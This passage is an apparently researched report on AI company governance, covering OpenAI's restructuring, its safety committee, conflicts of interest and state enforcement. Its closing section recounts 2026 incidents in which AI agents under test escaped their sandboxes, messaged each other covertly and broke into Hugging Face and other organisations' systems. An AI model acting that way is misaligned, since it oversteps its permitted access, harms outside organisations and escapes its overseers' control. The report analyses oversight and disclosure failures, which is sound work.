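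*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law-review article, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the company. It argues that the two-tier structure leaves a social mission exposed to an unchecked parent company with different motives. On this view, the directors had too little power. With a secure veto over the trademarks, they might have hurt Unilever just as much, but they would have got what they wanted. "Double trouble" seems most likely when guardians have enough power to start a dispute but not enough to win it.

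### Too little or too much

People usually worry that mission guardians will give in to commercial pressure, the "amoral drift" that Hart and Zingales described. Hart and Zingales proposed taking power from ordinary shareholders, for instance through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why that may not work at an AI company. Employees paid a salary usually want their employer to be stable, because they lose their jobs if it fails and gain little if it booms. Stock changes what they want by giving them a share of the gains.

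Suppose a company is considering a release that is equally likely to triple its value or destroy it. An engineer who receives only a salary would risk her job without sharing in the gain. A colleague with $1 million of stock would hold $1.5 million on average after the release, and if the company fails, a competitor will probably hire him. He has good reason to press for the release, and he may leave if a guardian opposes it.

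The chapter considers two remedies. One is to pay staff in shares whose number depends on whether the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. But a board that had already drifted from the mission might measure safety generously. Some harms would also appear long after three years, and a much longer wait would put off recruits. The other remedy is to pay staff in cash raised through unusual kinds of debt. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals, and another would turn into stock if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting existing shareholders. Few investors want to buy such debt. The chapter concludes that people who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

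Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and guardians' pay cannot be tied to success because nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to write it into a contract. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Such guardians might yield to investors to avoid conflict, but they might also pursue a favourite cause or overestimate what they can achieve, and nobody could remove them before the damage was done. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at risk would have started either the Ben & Jerry's fight or the one at OpenAI.

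Each theory explains a different part of OpenAI's crisis. Pressure from staff and Microsoft accounts for Altman's return, while Fried and Reiter are more concerned with his dismissal. Their claim that the dismissal set back the board's own mission is weaker than the same claim about Ben & Jerry's. It rests largely on the fact that Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to found competitors. Their departures may have made OpenAI less safe, but nobody has measured the effect, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety.

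The two sides also disagree less about the near future than their theories suggest. Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat the events of 2023. The company presumably chose them because it expected them to behave differently, and they know that engineers can take a blocked project elsewhere. These directors may well be tempted to put profit or growth first, as the theory of amoral drift predicts. Fried and Reiter expect the danger of overreach to grow over decades because nobody can predict who will be on the board, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 would have expected a quiet board of ice-cream directors to produce a dispute over Israel.

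### Foundation-owned companies

Guardians who choose their own successors are common in Europe. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026) lists the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg, Ikea and Rolex as companies governed by enterprise foundations, which are nonprofits that can legally hold controlling stakes in businesses. If these foundations count as mission guardians, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are not the only companies that have had them.

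Fried and Reiter define mission guardians narrowly, which excludes well-known companies owned by foundations or trusts. A guardian must be able to override outside investors, and the mission must have conflicted sharply with those investors' interests from the start. Some of the excluded companies have no outside investors. Others have them, but the controlling body needs the company to make money.

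| Company | Who guards the mission or controls the company | Outside investors | How profit affects the controlling body's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Independent directors, alongside Unilever | Yes, through Unilever | The social mission could require giving up profit |
| OpenAI | The directors of its nonprofit | Yes | Benefiting humanity could require giving up profit |
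| Anthropic | A trust that elects most directors | Yes | The trust has no financial stake |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most directors | Yes | Profit pays for medical research and charity |
| Hershey | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Profit pays for a school |
| Bosch | A trust with 93% of the votes | No | Profit pays for a separate charitable foundation's work |
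| Patagonia | A trust with all the votes | No | The other shares belong to a nonprofit |

The legal duties differ too. The trustees who control Hershey, the American chocolate maker, must keep funding the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. Novo Nordisk's foundation has four objectives. It must give the company a stable basis for its business and research, which it can do mainly by keeping control. It must also support medical research, hospital research on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which cost money. Danish law makes directors liable if they intentionally or negligently cause the company a loss. Fried and Reiter suggest the same analysis probably applies to most Danish foundation-owned companies,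 including Carlsberg.

Eldar and Ørberg make the same distinction more generally. A nonprofit may control a company to obtain income for charity or to make the business itself follow a mission. Novo Nordisk is an example of the first and OpenAI of the second. The distinction is imperfect, because OpenAI's nonprofit also gains when the company's value rises. Still, a nonprofit that wants dividends has little reason to stop a profitable product.

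Research on foundation-owned companies is mildly encouraging. According to *Amoral Drift*, they have been "relatively successful" at making profits, although researchers have studied few American examples because few have existed since the 1970s. The same research, largely by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, suggests that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps protect the mission from the profit motive, and that these companies do well when the directors think of themselves as the owners. Those two findings are hard to reconcile, since a director who feels like an owner may not keep much distance from the business. The Hershey evidence is less favourable. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that control by the trust had costs for the company because trustees do not always want what other investors want.

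Hwang and Lund are more optimistic in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025). They point out that nonprofit businesses survive and often thrive without shareholder control, in industries from brewing to AI, and they credit a strong sense of purpose. Eldar and Ørberg reply in *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025) that such accounts often oversimplify. That objection matters here because good profits at Novo Nordisk show that self-appointed controllers can run a business well, but are poor evidence of whether they would give up a large profit to protect the public. A foundation with a duty to keep insulin cheap, even at investors' expense, would be a closer test for OpenAI.

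Fried and Reiter's claim of uniqueness therefore holds within their narrow definition, but that definition leaves a very small sample. Anthropic has had no such breakdown, so the pair's warning rests on two failures with different causes. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its guardians fell out openly with its owner, while OpenAI's breakdown came about four years after it took in outside investors. Two cases are enough to show that guardians can overreach, but too few for an investor to estimate how likely that is.

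The authors nonetheless predict that few companies will again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the guardians' power. Eldar and Ørberg instead argue that the law should make nonprofits that guard a mission more independent of investors, and they cite OpenAI as a reason.

### From ice cream to dangerous models

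Unilever and its investors bore most of the measurable cost when the Ben & Jerry's directors misjudged their power, but if an AI company releases a dangerous model, much of the harm may fall on people who own no shares and have no vote. In Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), supporters of unusual governance at AI companies argue that ordinary boards are poorly equipped for such risks. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the difference and say they do not know whether guardians like OpenAI's are good for society.

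The difference can reverse the judgment on a cautious guardian. Suppose the guardians of an AI company block ten releases, each of which would have earned investors $1 billion. Nine of the models were harmless, but the tenth would have done $50 billion of damage to outsiders. Investors lose $10 billion and could reasonably say the guardians did too much. Society as a whole gains, even though the guardians were wrong about nine of the releases.

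That calculation assumes that nobody else releases a similar model. Fried and Reiter argue that if only one or two companies have guardians, competitors will rush to take up the projects they abandon. In the example, blocking ten releases is worth the cost only if blocking the tenth has more than a one-in-five chance of preventing the damage, rather than leaving a competitor to cause it. The problem is milder for an ice-cream company's guardians, who can still keep their own brand out of stores even if another brand takes its place.

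The danger that guardians will pursue a cause of their own may be larger at an AI company. Ben & Jerry's had 11 written priorities, and its directors still entered a dispute over selling ice cream in the West Bank, which was hard to connect to those priorities and which no test could have settled. A mission such as "benefits all of humanity" is far broader. Guardians who could only stop unsafe releases would have less room to pursue other causes, because they would have to argue from test results, which may be ambiguous but which the company's own researchers could dispute.

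The closest parallel between Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI is how the guardians lost. Unilever moved the Israeli business out of the reach of Ben & Jerry's directors, and OpenAI's employees threatened to move its research to Microsoft. In both cases the guardians had authority over a company, but what they wanted to control could be moved out of it. The threat of employees leaving should be weaker when guardians delay one release than when they dismiss a chief executive. Employees have much less reason to resign over a six-week delay than over the prospect of their shares becoming worthless.

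## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its safety committee

A nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's business after the crisis of November 2023, but in 2024 the company proposed to end that control. Two state attorneys general could object: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds charitable assets. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings therefore represented everyone in this matter, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could outperform people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

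OpenAI dropped the proposal in May 2025. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) described the change as its nonprofit board's own decision, made after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general's offices. Under the new plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group, runs the business, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remains in control. The plan also removed the caps on investors' returns. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to object. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General's Office (2025) and the nonprofit, and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection. This report calls these two documents the restructuring agreements.

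### How the Foundation controls the company

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, worth some $130 billion. Its control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors. Selling new stock dilutes the Foundation's stake but leaves this right intact. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, calculated the effect of a sale in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares, the earlier holders now own 730/852 of the company, and the Foundation's stake has shrunk from 26% to about 22.3%. The smaller stake is worth more than before, about $190 billion.

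The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum applies the word "sole" only to its power to appoint them, so it is unclear whether anyone else can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of stock that could vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

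The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its Class N rights. In California, the period starts only when Attorney General Rob Bonta's office has all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, so if he objected to a deal, he would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

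The memorandum sets no comparable deadline for OpenAI to report an incident or a risky release. It requires senior managers to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and OpenAI must supply timely information for those meetings. OpenAI must also announce in advance any material change to its safety committee's authority. The attorneys general are therefore likely to learn of problems about as quickly as an ordinary board that meets quarterly, unless they ask sooner or OpenAI volunteers the information.

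### The rule that only the mission counts

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The law normally requires a PBC's board to balance such interests against its mission. Not For Private Gain calls this restriction the most important concession that the attorneys general obtained.

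Suppose delaying a model's release by two months would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the lower risk and release the model. OpenAI's directors may not count the $2 billion as a loss to investors, but they could argue that losing the sales would let a less careful competitor get ahead, which would harm the mission. A director who wants to release the model can usually restate investors' interests as an argument about humanity in this way.

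The rule's scope is also unclear, because OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues". The phrase must cover the release of a model that can break into computer networks and presumably excludes the price of a ChatGPT subscription, but it might or might not cover a contract with the Pentagon.

Not For Private Gain graded OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this rule because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The coalition describes a series of poor decisions by employees, but the rule binds the PBC's directors and safety committee members. Showing a breach would require evidence that they considered the question and let money influence their decision, and no such evidence is public.

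The rule's strength depends on how the mission is worded. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that advocates published a year after the restructuring, accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. That change has less legal effect than the accusation implies, because the memorandum defines the mission as the one written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Jennings's office describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Not For Private Gain, which is not a lenient grader, found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and graded OpenAI compliant. Employees and customers may still infer something about the company's priorities from the shorter statement.

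### From test results to a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require, is called the Preparedness Framework. A decision to release a model passes through four steps:

1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, including in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in AI research, and compare the results with the framework's thresholds.
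2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and advises the company's leaders.
3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees the decision. It can require more safeguards or halt the release, even if the model is within the company's own thresholds.

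The last power matters most in borderline cases. Suppose a model scores just below the threshold for "critical" cyber capability. The advisory group finds the safeguards adequate and the chief executive approves the release, but the committee learns that the evaluators spent only three days on the hardest tests and asks for two more weeks. Management could not refuse on the grounds that the model passed, because the memorandum lets the committee halt a release that the thresholds would permit.

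The agreements describe the committee's power in two ways. One paragraph of the memorandum says the committee may require safeguards or stop a release. Another says a contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety. If the committee is slow to respond when a model is ready, the company could release it under the first description but would have to wait under the second. OpenAI has not published the contract. The committee's chair has testified about asking for data "prior to final review", which suggests that the committee normally reviews a model before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, is less definite, stating that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

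The same post divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The committee has explicit power to halt "the release of models or AI systems". It also oversees development, so it could probably demand safeguards during training, but the memorandum does not mention stopping a training run. Staff may have been testing and using a model for weeks before the committee reviews its launch, and the Hugging Face attack came from models under test.

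OpenAI's written safety rules have not kept up with its new structure. It last revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the document in September 2026, it still did not distinguish the Foundation from the PBC or mention the committee's power to override the thresholds. OpenAI had promised only to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it, so the delay was not necessarily a breach. It is harder to excuse OpenAI's failure to set out safeguards for critical capabilities before any of its models reached that level, as it had intended. On 1 September it classified its Astra model as critical for cyber capability without having done so. The coalition argues that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow training in the meantime.

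In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. It is narrower than the Preparedness Framework. It mostly covers models that people outside the company can use, makes consulting outsiders optional, and omits the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the Frontier Governance Framework, but where the Preparedness Framework goes further, the public depends on management to follow it and on the committee to notice if management does not.

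### What the committee has done

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, after disbanding a team that worked on controlling highly capable AI. That September it became an independent oversight committee of the board. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, its members were the chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the only director who kept his seat in 2023; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. They had already reviewed the safety tests of o1-preview, a reasoning model, before its launch.

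The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before the final review had delayed models many other times. He also said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter testified under oath from first-hand knowledge, so the committee has almost certainly delayed releases. But he was describing his own committee's work, and the published excerpts do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the reasons. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays mattered little to them. A better test would be whether they accepted a halt to an important launch shortly before a competitor's.

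Nothing public shows how often the committee meets. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations, and by September it had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can overrule the company on safety, though he was answering a question about research staff, so it shouldn't be given too much weight.

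The Foundation could address the shortage by asking the company for staff. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The relevant paragraph puts this duty on the company and does not mention the safety committee, so the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in claiming that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Not For Private Gain's grade of "potentially noncompliant" would be justified if the Foundation had asked for help and the company had refused, but no such request or refusal is publicly known. Employees on loan from the company would have to judge their colleagues' work, so the committee might do better to hire its own staff.

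Kolter has better access to information than the outside directors had in November 2022, when they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. The company must also give him whatever it regularly gives that board, and anything further it gives the board on safety. This access helps only if managers report problems to the board. If a warning never gets beyond the research staff, Kolter won't see it in the directors' papers, although the committee can use its general power of oversight to ask. The directors of Blue Bell, the ice-cream maker, failed to hear of listeria in their plants for much the same reason. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

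### Two boards with almost the same members

In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The Foundation has the formal power to dismiss that board if it neglects the mission, but those nine would have been judging their own conduct.

The overlap between the boards is less of a legal problem on safety than on most other questions, because the mission-only rule gives a director the same duty on both boards. It also has a practical advantage, since people who direct the company know more about it than outsiders do. On most other questions, the duties differ. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, for example, the PBC's directors must consider what is good for its stockholders, while the Foundation's directors must decide whether the terms protect the mission. The agreements address this with annual training on both sets of duties,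 which the company's own compliance chief provides with outside lawyers.

They also required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. That left nine of 11 Foundation directors on both boards.

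The *Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement, but criticizes OpenAI for doing the bare minimum "at the last minute". The appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline, so "at the last minute" is an exaggeration. Christiano's appointment plainly satisfies Delaware's condition that the Foundation's board have at least two directors who are not on the PBC's board. California's condition is less clear. It requires that "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors then in office should have left the PBC's board, which would have reduced the overlap more than adding a newcomer did. If it means whoever is in office at the deadline, Christiano counts.

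In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these were subjective beliefs. He gave two main reasons for the risk. AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Developers also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining the board because the company could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

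Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His committee does not yet meet that standard, since outsiders know of its two formal delays only through testimony in a lawsuit. He brings technical knowledge that most directors lack, and because he has stated his fears publicly, approving a reckless release without explanation would embarrass him. But he is one member of a committee and has no vote on the company's board.

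### Directors who do business with OpenAI

At the time of the restructuring, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in an article carried by LAist. Not For Private Gain later counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The *Report Card* also cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, an AI chipmaker, signed about two months after the memorandum.

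| Person | Role at OpenAI | Outside interest |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, on both boards | Stakes in Cerebras, in Retro Biosciences and in Helion, an energy company in talks to sell OpenAI power (about $1.7 billion) |
| Greg Brockman | President | Stake in Cerebras |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | On both boards; an original SSC member | Runs Quora, a major customer; stake in Cerebras |
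| Adebayo Ogunlesi | On both boards | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | On both boards | Runs the bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | On both boards | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

The *OpenAI Report Card* calls some of these dealings "self-dealing", but a stake alone does not prove that. It also matters whether the person disclosed the stake, stayed out of the decision and got OpenAI a fair price, and OpenAI has not published its conflict-of-interest policy. The ties also differ in how they might affect safety. A bank that uses ChatGPT would probably not suffer much if a new model came out a month late, but a chip supplier depends on OpenAI's demand for computing power, which a long pause in training would reduce. D'Angelo's position is therefore the most awkward, because he owns part of such a supplier and is an original member of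 the committee that can delay models.

Under the memorandum, a majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. Independent directors cannot be managers or employees, or have any interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgment. The board therefore decides whether its own members are independent. If it treated every tie on Not For Private Gain's list as disqualifying, only three of its nine directors (Nakasone, Seligman and Sue Desmond-Hellmann) would qualify. If it considers the other ties harmless, OpenAI easily meets the requirement, because Altman is the only manager among the nine. The coalition's grade of "potentially noncompliant" is fair because compliance depends on judgments that the board has not explained.

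According to the *Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. A U.S. House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk also challenged the restructuring in his lawsuit, and his lawyer called the planned conversion unlawful. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Bonta's office declined to join the suit, as reported in Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

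The trial in the spring of 2026 did not undo the restructuring, and that September the Foundation still held its Class N shares and its power over the company's directors. The trial did make public Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation, and more about Altman's and D'Angelo's investments. But a competitor's lawsuit is an unreliable way to learn about a safety committee, because it happens once and the lawyers ask about whatever helps their clients.

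### Who can enforce the agreements

The parties to the memorandum are Bonta's office and the nonprofit, and neither can end it alone. They must take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him, so he could try to reopen the matter if that information proved false or incomplete. Jennings can act in Delaware on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries. Members of the public are not parties, although the mission is meant to benefit them.

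The Foundation can enforce its contracts with the company, but most of its directors would be on both sides of the dispute. Only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance competing interests, and they have little reason to sue over safety, because OpenAI's rule excludes stockholders' financial interests from safety decisions. That leaves the two attorneys general as the main enforcers.

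Both attorneys general were satisfied with the terms in 2025. Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". Bonta said that the concessions he had secured ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and would prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, had wanted him to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. In May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments.

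Bonta took a harder line after the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the PBC. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about the safety of their testing. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the regular meetings required by the memorandum did not give his office the information it wanted.

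OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that since the attack the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI company had identified, and that the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

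The suit relies on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, rather than on a breach of the memorandum. This lets Bonta argue about what OpenAI did and told the public without having to prove what its directors were thinking. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for a company valued at $852 billion, though the court could count violations differently. The injunction Bonta also seeks could matter far more, because a judge could order OpenAI to adopt testing safeguards that its safety committee arguably already had the power to require.

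## The 2026 AI agent incidents: who found out, who was told and who stopped work

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-documented cases happened while the companies were training or testing models, before any launch that a board might review. Directors could learn of these cases only if staff noticed and reported them.

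OpenAI has published a timeline of one case, the July attack on Hugging Face that led to California's lawsuit. The timeline shows how far each warning was passed on inside the company.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

In May OpenAI was training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents in these runs were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another. Despite this, in late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents reaching the internet. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it on 26 August.

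On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to suspicious activity on the research network. They traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and learned that the agents were using an unauthorised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, possibly because hacking during such a test can look like a sign that the test is working.

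A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, removed the access the agents had gained, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although one team had come across it in May and another in June. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

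Hugging Face detected the attack itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

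The California Attorney General's Office gives a less favourable account in its complaint, saying OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI discovered the agents' activity through its own alert and linked it to the attack through the exchange with Hugging Face. If the report is accurate, OpenAI would probably have discovered without help that its agents were out of control, but might have taken longer to learn whom they had harmed.

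Eight weeks passed between the sighting in late May and the announcement. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the break-in, so there was time to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the break-in, because when OpenAI interrupted its tests in July, it restarted them before it understood what the agents had been doing.

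At Blue Bell, managers knew about the listeria but did not tell the directors. At OpenAI, the failure began lower in the company. News of the May sighting did not reach the leaders who handled the July security incident, so they could not have told the board what it meant, even if a rule had required them to report everything they knew.

The first public sign that a board committee was involved came on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, when OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The committee may have heard about the attack earlier, but the technical report describes response teams reporting to "executive leadership", which is not the same as the committee.

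Outsiders waited longer for an explanation. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, and neither company had yet disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report came out 36 days after the first announcement, which is reasonable for a forensic investigation, but OpenAI could have published a short timeline much sooner.

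### How long the companies took to give notice

The table compares the incidents by disclosure delay, meaning how long the company took to discover the event and then to notify those affected or the public. All dates are in 2026. Where a source gives only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Company and target | When it happened | When the company found out | When it gave notice | Delay from event to notice |
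|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs in late May; link made on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July | 9 days to the victim, 10 to the public |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | The Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Unclear | During a review of its models' activity | The public in late September | Unknown |
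| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | The public on 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
| Google | May | Unclear | Confirmed in September | 93 to 152 days |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | The public by 26 August | Unknown |

The Hugging Face dates are the most reliable, because OpenAI published them in detail and they are consistent with Hugging Face's own announcement. The date when OpenAI discovered the problem depends on what counts as discovery, because at least one employee saw agents behaving this way more than six weeks before the attack, but nobody understood the behaviour until 20 July.

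Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes the breached site as one for health care statistics and gives no dates, which makes the 84-day figure less certain. The most important missing fact is when OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI told the government within days if it found the breach in early September while searching old records, but kept quiet for weeks if it found it in July.

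The US websites belonged to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had "interacted in unexpected ways" with them, in the words of CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That phrase could describe anything from excessive traffic to a break-in.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into the working systems of real organisations. It published the first three within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had held the evidence for the earliest case since April, but apparently nobody had looked for it.

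Anthropic took months to notice that its agents had broken out, but at most nine days to tell the public once it knew. Better monitoring could have brought the disclosure forward by three months, whereas a shorter legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference. The case also shows that one company's disclosure can help the people who oversee its competitors, because they then know what to ask for.

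Meta's incident is harder to classify because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports only that Meta, like Anthropic, acknowledged in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. ITPro has traced misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing firm, Irregular. A director who asks only about the company's own research staff would miss a fault at a contractor, and one contractor's mistake can affect several companies.

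California law generally gives developers 15 days to alert state regulators when a loss of control over a model causes injury or damage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). Only the Hugging Face notice came within 15 days of the event, though Anthropic's came within 15 days of discovery. This does not show that the other companies broke the law, because the duty depends on the harm done and the notice goes to the state rather than the victim.

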